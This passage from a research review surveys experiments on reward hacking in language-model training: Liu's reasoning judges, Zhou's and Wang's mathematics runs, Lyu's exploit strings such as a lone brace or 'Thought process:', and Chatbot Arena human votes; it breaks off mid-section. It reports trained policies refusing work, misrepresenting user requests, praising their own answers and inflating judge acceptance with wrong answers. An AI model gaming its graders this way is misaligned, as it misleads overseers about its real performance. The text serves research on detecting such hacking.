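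The policy did less impressively on the benchmark's hard prompts, mostly software and mathematics problems. It scored 39.1%, just above Qwen3-32B at 38.2% and well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 27.4%. The baseline for these prompts was stronger, o3-mini instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so this score isn't directly comparable with the earlier one.

Training with a pairwise judge produced even higher scores. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge to pick the better of two answers, and rewarded each of the Llama policy's answers by how often it beat the others sampled for the same prompt. After a statistical correction for the style of the answers, the resulting policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with o3 on both. Without the correction, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%. The policy used a related trick, misrepresenting what the user had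 asked for and praising its own answer. A policy trained against a non-reasoning pairwise judge showed the familiar fall in gold score instead. The pairwise runs took about six times as long, so the team tried only one judge size and one policy.

Only the Llama policies reached such scores on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues suspect that the two Qwen policies did not because of a difference between the starting models. Training a small model against a reasoning judge therefore does not always put it near the top of a leaderboard. But one model trained this way did get there, and nothing in its benchmark score showed that it was refusing to do the work.

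### Agreement on a fixed test did not predict the outcome

Before any policy training, Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They also trained several judge variants to see what made the reasoning judges different. One learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without copying the gold judge's reasoning. Another was a non-reasoning judge given a rubric that the gold judge had written for each prompt. Two more copied shorter reasoning that the gold judge produced at lower effort settings.

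| Training judge | Static agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold score later in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Mixed, mostly below high effort |
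| 4B, distilled reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning by reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Fell |

Training against the judge with the highest agreement made the gold score fall, and the judge behind the 89.6% result ranked sixth of eight. With 738 examples, gaps of a point or two could be partly chance, which is another reason not to choose a judge by such a test. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point, but training against them had opposite results.

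Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on new comparisons held up equally well when used to pick the best of 1,000 responses. Their reward models were all of one kind and differed only in size and data, so a fixed test may still be useful for comparing judges of the same kind. In Liu's experiment, the judges differed in how they reached a score, and the test did not predict how well they would hold up.

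Researchers can measure how often the two judges agree on the answers that training produces. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which uses the same design to test a safeguard, measured every 50 steps how often the training judge and gold judge ranked the current policy's answers the same way. This shows when a small judge starts to rank answers differently from the large one. It wouldn't have exposed Liu's refusing policy, because both judges scored the refusals highly.

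Judges that reasoned were effective only when they copied the gold judge's reasoning at length. The high-effort judge wrote about 980 tokens (word fragments) per verdict, compared with 200 for the medium-effort judge and 43 for the low-effort one. Liu and colleagues infer that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning is essential to making it effective.

A less flattering explanation is that distillation passed on the gold judge's weaknesses. A policy trained against a close copy of the gold judge would learn to exploit weaknesses that both judges share, which would raise its gold score, while one trained against a judge with different weaknesses would exploit those and get a lower gold score. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from the researchers', and both may be partly right. Either way, the method requires the gold judge's reasoning to copy, and a developer whose gold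 standard is a group of human raters has only their choices or, at best, some short written explanations.

### A second experiment with the opposite ranking

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (October 2026) reported in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that reasoning judges usually trained worse policies. The task was creative writing. The gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model finetuned on pairs of Reddit stories, picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. The training judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. They trained the policies with an online form of DPO, in which the training judge keeps labelling new pairs of the policy's own stories.

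At every size, judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test more often than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained against the direct judges reached a higher peak gold rating. The average gap was 126 Elo points, which in chess corresponds to winning about 67% of the time. In five of the eight comparisons, the gap was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. Further training could also make a reasoning judge worse to train against. One version with 79.2% accuracy on the fixed test produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

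The reasoning judges in the two experiments were trained differently, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Raychev's gold judge gave verdicts without reasoning, so the reasoning judges had no reasoning to copy and were trained by reinforcement learning alone. In Liu's experiment, judges trained that way also led to falling gold scores. Both sets of results are consistent with the idea that a policy does well with the gold judge when the training judge resembles it. Raychev's direct-answer judges resembled the gold judge, which also answered directly and came from the same model family. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility but say their data can't settle it.

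A different judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, compared the best stories from both kinds of training. It chose those from the direct-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to an even split and does not confirm the ranking. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a direct-answer judge of the same size, 94% of the stories at the best checkpoint began with the same line, despite their high gold ratings. A judge that sees one prompt at a time can't detect this repetition, but a person reading ten of the stories would notice it.

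Some of the results agree with Gao's. Training against bigger judges generally produced better policies, and for direct-answer judges the improvement continued when the judge was more than three times the size of the policy. The results on policy size match Gao's less clearly. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked around step 130 and the two smallest near the end of the run, at about step 460, whereas Gao's two policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. This isn't a direct contradiction, because steps and KL divergence are different measures. Weakening DPO's pull towards the starting model raised the gold rating across the range tested, which suggests that the more tightly constrained runs ended before reaching their peak.

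### Reading the two curves

This design lets researchers change one thing at a time and see the whole curve. No plausible budget for human raters would have covered Gao's best-of-60,000 runs or Liu's comparisons of eight kinds of judge. The results are among the best evidence in this field for questions about how a small judge relates to a large one, such as whether more data delays the peak.

A falling gold score is also fairly strong evidence that something has gone wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues that a fixed bias in a judge shifts its whole curve by a constant, so it can't make the gold curve fall while the training curve rises. This doesn't hold if the bias changes, as it might if the gold judge wrongly marks down a new style that people would like. In most of these experiments, though, the small judges trained on limited data seem more likely to be wrong than the gold judge.

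For the same reason, a rising gold score is weaker evidence. The gold judge in Liu's experiment misjudged certain kinds of answers, which had no effect until the Llama policy began to write them. From then on, the judge's error grew with training and looked like progress. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy reward signals, describes this as hacking that had moved to the gold judge. The training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1 all agreed, but they were wrong about whether the policy was doing what users asked.

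Using several gold judges should help when their blind spots differ. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference score comes from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which each grade answers against a rubric and must all agree on the verdict for each criterion. Their agreement with human graders was in the range reported between human graders. However, this was static agreement, and the panel uses the same rubric as the training judge, so an omission in the rubric affects both scores. *Checking the Checkers* cites a case with medical rubrics in which a strong training judge did not become more likely to credit criteria wrongly, but judges working without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

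Liu and colleagues found the refusals by reading about a hundred answers. At the pace of Feng's raters, that would take one person around 12 hours, which is little compared with 120 hours on 64 GPUs. But refusals are easy to spot. If the policy had learned to state false things more confidently, a reader without the relevant knowledge might have been fooled too.

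## Experiments on problems with checkable answers

In mathematics, a program can do most of the checking that Liu and colleagues had to do by reading. Researchers train a policy against a judge that doesn't have the answer key, then compare the policy's answers with the key. If the judge accepts more answers after training but the policy doesn't get more of them right, the gain is false, and the researchers can measure it.

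Two rates describe such a judge. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The policy's accuracy and these two rates together determine how often the judge says yes:

acceptance = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

A policy can therefore raise its acceptance by solving more problems or by writing wrong answers that the judge finds easier to accept.

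Small models depend heavily on a reference solution when grading mathematics answers. In *ExpRL* (2026), Qwen3-4B misgraded 18% of answers when given a correct reference solution, 39% with none and 50% with a wrong one. For programming problems, removing the reference made almost no difference.

### Acceptance without accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and judge its own answers without seeing the answer key. Zhou then trained the model with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, the share of test answers accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had stayed at about 20%.

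The formula above gives the starting acceptance rate. Accuracy was 0.209, and the judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, so the overall rate was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716. Training didn't raise accuracy, and the 96% had little room to rise, so nearly all of the increase in acceptance came from wrong answers. In the run that Zhou describes in most detail, the judge ended up accepting 91% of wrong answers. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's overestimate didn't grow.

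An accuracy of 20% is very low for this model. Zhou caused it deliberately by requiring the policy to answer in a short fixed format with little room for reasoning. The judge's overestimate can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it must be small when the policy is usually right. When Zhou let the policy reason at length, its accuracy was 84% and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only 9 points.

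Judges that had taken no part in training also accepted a larger share of the policy's wrong answers after training. Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 48% to 57%. Even a rule that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers. A developer who had used any of these models as a held-out evaluator would have seen false progress.

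### Twelve policies and judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, by Haosen Wang, describes a larger experiment with separate, unchanging judges. Wang finetuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions, then trained them with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps. The judge read the problem and the solution and had to say whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward came from how strongly the judge leaned towards "Yes" over "No". Wang combined the two policies with eight judges to make 12 pairs and ran each pair two to four times. (Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the analysis and drafted the paper under his direction. Wang fixed the plan for each stage beforehand and lists where he departed from it.)

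The judge's acceptance rose in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded it. Average accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose more than 0.04 above its starting value in any pair, and it fell with the weaker judges.

| Source of reward | Policy | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Judge's acceptance, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 |
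| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 |
| Answer key | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.32 | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 |
| Answer key | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.65 | – |

The rows marked "Answer key" show a control in which Wang kept the same recipe but rewarded correct answers. On a larger set of 500 problems, this raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096). The recipe could therefore teach that policy some mathematics, though it didn't when judges supplied the rewards. The 0.5B policy gained 0.022 under the control (95% interval −0.015 to 0.059), which is no detectable gain. Its failure to improve under a judge is therefore little evidence against the judges. Its falls to 0.02 and 0.09 are better evidence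 against them, because its accuracy held steady under the answer key.

I would not lean on the 0.04 figure by itself.

On the same 200 problems, the control's best gain was 0.055 and the best judge-trained gain was 0.037, a difference of fewer than four problems. The values at step 150 are better evidence. By then the control scored above its starting point, while every judge-trained pair scored, on average, at or below its own.

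The count of right answers was also slightly off. When Wang's program found no marked result in an answer, it took the last number, so it read "240 oysters in 2 hours" as 2. He and Claude read 300 accepted answers that the program had scored as wrong and found that 17 were right, too few to change the results.

### A gain that was mostly sharper sampling

In 11 of the 12 pairs, the answers the policy wrote during training became more accurate at first. In one case accuracy rose from 0.23 to 0.47, but the same policy's accuracy on held-out problems barely changed.

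During training, accuracy is measured on answers the policy generates by sampling each word at random according to its probabilities. In the held-out test, the policy always takes the most likely next word, which researchers call greedy decoding. Suppose a policy puts 60% of its probability on the right answer to a problem. It gets that problem right 60% of the time when sampling, and almost always with greedy decoding. If training raises that probability to 90%, sampled accuracy rises by 30 points but greedy accuracy stays the same. Wang calls this "sampling sharpening".

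To test for sharpening, Wang measured four of the rising pairs after 50 steps with both sampled and greedy decoding. The 1.5B policy trained against the 3B judge gained 0.23 in sampled accuracy and 0.035 in greedy accuracy, and the interval for the greedy gain included zero. The 0.5B policy with the same judge gained 0.13 and 0.004. Runs rewarded by the answer key showed the same pattern at that stage, so sharpening is not a sign of judge hacking. It is a real improvement for someone who samples at random, but a user could get much of it without training by lowering the sampling temperature.

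### What the accepted errors looked like

One of the problems says that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and asks for the total. At step 57 of a run against the 7B judge, the 1.5B policy correctly worked out 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy. It then wrote:

5 + 8 + 28 = 31

The sum is 41. The judge gave the solution 0.82 out of 1, well within the range it accepted.

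Most of the accepted errors were of this ordinary kind. Among 220 accepted answers that the program had marked wrong, the first mistake was a wrong plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation, in 127 cases. It was an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. In nearly every pair, the accepted wrong answer was shorter than the rejected one, so padding doesn't explain why these answers were accepted.

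Wang found two wrong answers that the 0.5B policy had written to another problem before training, and the 3B judge already accepted one of them, with a score of 0.32. By step 22 the policy was writing a different wrong answer to that problem, and the judge scored it 0.68.

### Better judges gave less away

Wang measured each judge before training by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and these judges ranged from 0.68 to 0.89. For the depth of hacking he used the share of the remaining room that the false-positive rate had used up:

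depth = (false-positive rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

With the 7B Qwen judge and the 0.5B policy, the rate rose from 0.16 to 0.47, a depth of about 0.37. With the 1B OLMo judge, it rose from 0.43 to 0.99, a depth of nearly 1.

Over the 12 pairs, the Spearman correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, and −1 would mean that a judge with a higher AUC always had a lower depth. Larger judges also did better within each family, but size was a poor guide across families. Against the 0.5B policy, judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached depths of 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

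This result looks more encouraging for static tests than Liu's, but Wang's judges were all ordinary chat models that gave one-word verdicts. He doesn't claim that the pattern holds for judges finetuned to check mathematics.

A judge's own quality may matter more than its lead over the policy in delaying hacking. Hacking reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps when a 3B judge scored a 0.5B policy, and after about 90 steps when a 7B judge scored a 1.5B policy. The 3B judge was hacked sooner even though it had the larger lead over its policy, both in parameter ratio and in measured skill.

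That comparison counts against the lead as the whole explanation, but 12 pairs are too few to separate the lead from the judge's AUC properly. Wang's measure of the lead is the judge's AUC on a different scale, minus a constant for each policy, and there were only two policies, so the two explanations rank the pairs in much the same way. The lead's correlation with depth was −0.30, and the interval for the difference between the two correlations ran from −0.95 to 0.00. For the pace of hacking, neither correlation was clearly different from zero. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did. For judges that are weaker than their policies, Wang cites a study of debate training by Kenton and colleagues, in which weakening the judge further made hacking faster.

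### A judge that did teach mathematics

A good enough judge should produce real gains, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports some. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 100 steps on MATH, a set of competition problems, using two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. Neither judge saw the answer key. One was an ordinary LLM judge whose reward came from the probabilities it gave to its possible verdicts. The other had an extra trained layer that outputs a probability for each option.

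| Source of reward | Accuracy on MATH500 after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary 27B judge | 75.5% |
| 27B judge with the extra layer | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The experiment included a random reward because earlier researchers had seen Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards were meaningless. Here, training on the random reward gained only 0.6 points, which is within the noise, so the other gains came from the judges. With the extra layer, the judge's average reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout, whereas hacking would have pushed it above.

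Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which makes the judge with the extra layer. Each result comes from a single training run, and testing one checkpoint twice gave 74.9% and 73.9%, so the 1.3-point difference between the two judges means little, as Agnihotri and Kapoor note. The result for the ordinary judge may be more useful, because training against it required no special product and still produced about 70% of the gain from training against the answer key.

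Better judges may explain why this worked when Wang's runs didn't. Their AUC on the policy's own answers was 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.89 at best for Wang's. But the policy, problems and training recipe were different too, and the policy wrote 25,600 training answers, compared with 9,600 in 150 of Wang's steps. The judge's size relative to the policy can't fully explain the difference, because Wang's 7B judge was also about 15 times the size of his smaller policy.

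The advantage shrank on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy only on problems that the starting model solved at most three times in eight. Training with the judge that had the extra layer raised accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the answer key. The difference could be due to chance, but the judge had clearly begun to overestimate how often answers were right. It gave them an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were right.

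### Judges that can see the right answer

A judge that is given the answer key only has to decide whether two answers match. Simple programs already do this, but they miss equivalents such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that such programs recognised only 86% of correct answers on average, so they had a 1.5-billion-parameter model recheck the answers the program rejected. Here too, the judge improved the true result. A 7B policy trained with this combination averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when the program worked alone.

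Huang and colleagues then finetuned the small judge to make it more accurate. On a fixed test, it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the program had missed, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But it was a worse training signal. The policy's best average was 55.6%, and according to *Checking the Checkers*, the judge's reward diverged from the true reward at around step 450. The policy had found strings that the judge wrongly accepted as correct answers, which for judges of this kind can be as short as a single opening brace.

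Random errors appear to do much less harm in experiments. *Checking the Checkers* cites a run in which researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the policy still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains this by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. As long as the difference is above zero, errors mostly slow learning, and the paper advises developers to measure it early.

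One of Wang's weaker judges shows the risk of relying on an early measurement. Before training, at a threshold where it accepted 80% of correct answers, the 1B OLMo judge accepted 43% of wrong ones, a sizable difference of 0.37. During training, the policy's accuracy collapsed to 0.02 as the judge came to accept 99% of its wrong answers. The early measurement covered only answers written by the untrained policy. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states that its controlled noise doesn't model a judge's persistent blind spots.

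### Predicting which trick the policy finds

A judge may have a dozen blind spots, and a policy usually exploits one or two. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one comes first. They took 14 known tricks, including the lone brace, the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct. They tested how often each of seven judges accepted each trick as the answer to 471 problems, with the right answer in front of the judge. They also sampled 4,000 answers from the policy, a finetuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to see how often it produced each trick. Multiplying the two rates gives what they call exposure:

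exposure = how often the policy produces the trick × the judge's false-positive rate for it

Multiplying exposure by the 256 answers in a training step gives the expected number of times per step that the trick earns a reward at the start of training.

One of their runs shows why both rates matter. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time and the brace 69% of the time, so a test of the judge alone would have flagged "Thought process:". But the policy wrote "Thought process:" in only 0.66% of its answers and the brace in 2.46%, so the expected reward per step was about 1.5 for "Thought process:" and 4.3 for the brace. The policy began exploiting the brace at step 40.

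Twelve of the 36 main runs ended in exploitation. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the one with the highest false-positive rate came first in 6. Those 12 runs started from only three finetuned checkpoints, so they are not fully independent. Lyu and colleagues added six runs, each from a different checkpoint, using pairs of tricks for which exposure and one of its two components gave different predictions. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

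They also tried patching the judges. They repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one trick outright, and recorded their prediction of the next winning trick before training. Exposure predicted it correctly in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate in none. Where the rule blocked the trick that had won the original run, the policy found another, and exploitation started only 10 or 20 steps later. A developer who fixes blind spots one at a time, after each bad run, may have to repeat the process many times.

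Exposure predicts only which trick spreads first. In the run where the brace spread first, "Thought process:" started to spread ten steps later and had replaced the brace by the end. Once most answers in a group use the same trick, a different trick has an advantage if the judge accepts it more often.

The main weakness of the experiment is that Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the finetuning data. The original policy used any of the 14 tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers. At that rate, even a judge that accepted every trick would have given about 8 rewards for them in 300 steps, whereas the winning tricks in the main runs each collected between 234 and 804 rewards before their use rose sharply. The planted tricks made up about a quarter of the finetuning examples in the main runs and 3 to 4% in the six extra runs. Three runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation.

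Policies do sometimes find such strings on their own. *Checking the Checkers* cites one run in which 94% of outputs became "Thought Process:", and another experiment where 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Still, Lyu's figures suggest that a small policy with clean finetuning data may never produce a given trick often enough to learn it in a short run.

Policies produce fluent wrong answers without anyone planting them. At the start of Wang's runs, about 78% of the 0.5B policy's sampled answers were wrong, and the 1B OLMo judge accepted 43% of wrong answers. With 64 answers per step, that makes roughly 21 rewarded errors per step. In Lyu's main runs, no trick spread at an exposure below about 2, though the comparison is loose because Wang's errors don't follow a single pattern. With so many errors rewarded, it is unsurprising that Wang's weakest judges failed within about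 20 steps.

### Why hard problems are riskier

In Lyu's runs, exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, but not on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Seven of 12 matched pairs of runs showed this difference, and the other five showed no exploitation.

Much of the difference can be traced to how GRPO turns rewards into updates. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes the policy towards that answer or away from it. Suppose accepted answers get 1 and rejected answers get 0, and the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight. The average is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), so each accepted answer has an advantage of

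(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

An accepted answer's advantage is 2.47 if it is the only one in the group that the judge accepts, but 0.35 if the judge accepts seven. An answer that tricks the judge therefore counts seven times as much when every other answer in the group fails, as often happens on a hard problem.

Rejected answers mirror this. A trick that the judge rejects costs the policy 0.35 when only one other answer succeeded and 2.47 when all seven others did. Averaging over both outcomes, a trick that the judge accepts with probability f has an expected advantage of

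(f − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7)

One judge in the experiment accepted the lone brace 63% of the time. The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all answers on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones. At these rates, the brace has an expected advantage of about 1.0 on hard problems and roughly zero on easy ones, where an honest attempt does just as well.

Removing the division by the standard deviation, as one variant of GRPO does, wouldn't solve this. An accepted answer would still count about twice as much on hard problems, by Lyu and colleagues' figures. The two sets of problems had different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. But Zhou's overestimates were largest where accuracy was lowest, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was too generous on hard problems, which also suggests that difficulty plays a part. This is a problem for anyone training a small model, because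 training has most to offer on the problems the model fails.

### Correctness is only part of what people want

An answer key can be used to check only whether the final number is right. People also care whether the explanation is clear, the tone suits the user and the length is reasonable. Human raters didn't evaluate Wang's policies, so some may have become more pleasant to read even though their accuracy didn't change.

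Most of the policies had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and Zhou's largest had 14 billion. The problems were short, and Wang cut answers off at 256 tokens, which leaves little room for the kind of elaborate justification that persuaded the judges in Liu's experiment. A person can also spot the error in 5 + 8 + 28 within seconds, while errors in a long essay or a medical explanation take longer to find.

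## Experiments that end with human raters

An answer key can show that a policy solves more problems, but not that people prefer its answers. The direct test is to show someone answers from the trained policy and the untrained model side by side, without labels, and ask which is better. Few teams do this, presumably because of the cost. One of the largest tests comes from the team behind Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

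### Nine judges and one small model

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on answers ranked by a different reward model. They took 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena, and used the original model to generate 16 answers to each. Each reward model scored every answer. The answer it scored highest for each prompt became the preferred one, and another answer, from a randomly drawn rank, became the rejected one. The team used the same ranks for all nine reward models and trained every copy with DPO under identical settings, so the copies differed only in which reward model had ranked their training answers.

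Over six days in September 2024, about 6,100 visitors cast 12,190 votes on answers from these policies and three unmodified Llama models. The site hid the models' names until after each vote. Each model took part in about 2,000 comparisons.

Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, on the scale that chess ratings use:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−score difference/400))

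The best policy scored 38 Elo points higher than the untrained model, which implies a win rate against it of 1 / (1 + 10^(−38/400)), or 55%.

| Training judge | Arena Score (95% interval) | Win rate against untrained model | Score adjusted for style | Judge's accuracy on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 (1206–1226) | 55% | 1209 | 66.6% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 (1199–1219) | 54% | 1203 | 64.6% |
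| InternLM2-7B | 1204 (1194–1212) | 54% | 1201 | 62.1% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 (1191–1209) | 53% | 1197 | 59.1% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 (1181–1198) | 52% | 1185 | 60.6% |
| None (untrained) | 1178 (1168–1187) | – | 1177 | – |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 1176 (1166–1185) | 50% | 1171 | 62.4% |
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 49% | 1170 | 56.6% |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 49% | 1170 | 61.0% |
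| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 (1163–1180) | 49% | 1170 | 59.3% |

Four judges produced a clear improvement, since the intervals for their policies are entirely above the untrained model's. ArmoRM's policy also scored higher, but its interval overlaps the untrained model's. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 11-point gap is uncertain by about 13 points either way, so the gap could be due to chance.

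The other four judges produced no measurable gain, though they may have produced a small one. By the same rough calculation, the policy trained on Skywork-Llama's choices could be up to 11 points better than the untrained model, which would be a win rate of just under 52%. The votes rule out a gain as large as the one from either Athene judge.

A 55% win rate is a substantial improvement here. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 1228, only 50 points above the untrained 8B model, and training on one judge's choices closed about three quarters of that gap. The 8,000 pairs of answers are unlikely to have given the small model most of the knowledge of one nearly nine times its size. More likely, the votes depended heavily on qualities that a little training can change, such as how completely and clearly an answer addresses the question.

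Length and formatting explain only a little of the improvement. The team recalculated the scores with length and markdown (headings, lists, bold type) as separate factors, and the largest gain fell from 38 points to 32. The other four gains fell by between 2 and 5 points. The adjustment doesn't cover every superficial feature, so a confident tone would still count in a policy's favour.

Larger judges did not reliably produce better policies. The policy trained on the choices of the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron scored lowest of the nine, and the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 judge scored 31 points higher than the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version.

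DPO pushed each policy towards answers that its judge preferred, so each policy's score with its own judge presumably rose, but the main results consist of votes and don't show this. The four policies that failed may have hacked their judges, learning to give answers that only their own judges preferred, or they may have learned very little.

The optimisation was also mild, because each judge chose among 16 answers that the untrained model had written, and the policies never searched for new, higher-scoring ones. Reinforcement learning for hundreds of steps gives a policy far more opportunity to find answers that the judge scores too highly. Frick and colleagues warn that their results apply to this base model and to DPO, and that online methods such as PPO may be more prone to overoptimisation.

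Four of the paper's authors had also helped build the Athene reward models, which took the first two places. The voters didn't know which model they were rating, so the overlap can't have influenced their votes directly.

### Benchmark scores as a guide to the votes

A developer choosing a judge in 2024 would probably have consulted RewardBench, then the main public test for reward models. Among these nine judges, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies with lower Arena Scores. The team had picked judges that did well on RewardBench, so the judges' scores covered a narrow range. Small differences near the top of a public leaderboard may reflect mostly luck or tuning to the test.

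Frick and colleagues built a replacement benchmark from 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on the answers of 20 chatbots, plus 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. Of the measurements they tested, the best predictor of the nine Arena Scores was accuracy, or how often the reward model picks the same answer as the voter. The paper reports a correlation of 0.77 between the benchmark and the human results.

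A different measurement, how closely a judge's ranking of the 20 chatbots matches the human ranking, had almost no predictive value. In figures from LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Skywork-Gemma's ranking of the chatbots on hard prompts correlated with the human ranking at 0.95, the highest of the nine judges. Yet the judge picked the better of two answers only 57% of the time, the lowest of the nine, and the policy trained against it gained nothing. A judge's mistakes on single answers can average out over thousands of comparisons between chatbots, but a policy in training learns from those single answers. LMArena therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a judge for training and rank correlation to choose an evaluator of whole models.

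The team rescaled each judge's accuracy in six categories, including mathematics, coding and instruction following, and found that a judge's lowest scores, rather than its average, predicted the votes best, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They explain that a policy can exploit any domain in which its judge is weak. The cause in this experiment may be simpler. A judge that is poor at mathematics supplies bad training pairs for mathematics prompts, and these can harm the policy even if it exploits nothing.

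With only nine judges, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared a dozen measurements across many categories, so the highest correlation was bound to be partly due to chance. The accuracy figures in the table above, which cover hard prompts only, correlate with the Arena Scores at 0.71. Without the two Athene judges, that correlation drops to 0.28. Skywork-Llama was more accurate than three of the five judges whose policies scored above the untrained model, but its own policy didn't improve.

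So accuracy on human votes is a better guide than RewardBench, but still a weak one. This fits the earlier experiments, where static agreement was of some use for comparing Gao's reward models, which were all of one kind, but not for comparing Liu's more varied judges.

### A policy that GPT-4 liked and people didn't

Published tests with blinded human raters are still rare in 2025 and 2026. Two of these tests, on small language models trained against a judge, used 150 prompts each and seven raters in total.

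The first experiment is from *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on questions from Reddit, general instructions and writing tasks, and compared several sources of reward. GRM-Llama-3B is an ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 80,000 preference pairs. PrefBERT, which the team built, has 150 million parameters and was trained on 19,000 rated examples to predict an answer's quality rating, given a reference answer. Two older metrics measure how closely an answer matches the reference, ROUGE-L in wording and BERTScore in meaning.

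GPT-4 then graded the policies' answers from 1 to 5. Four of the authors graded the answers to 150 of the prompts using the same scale and criteria, with the models' names hidden.

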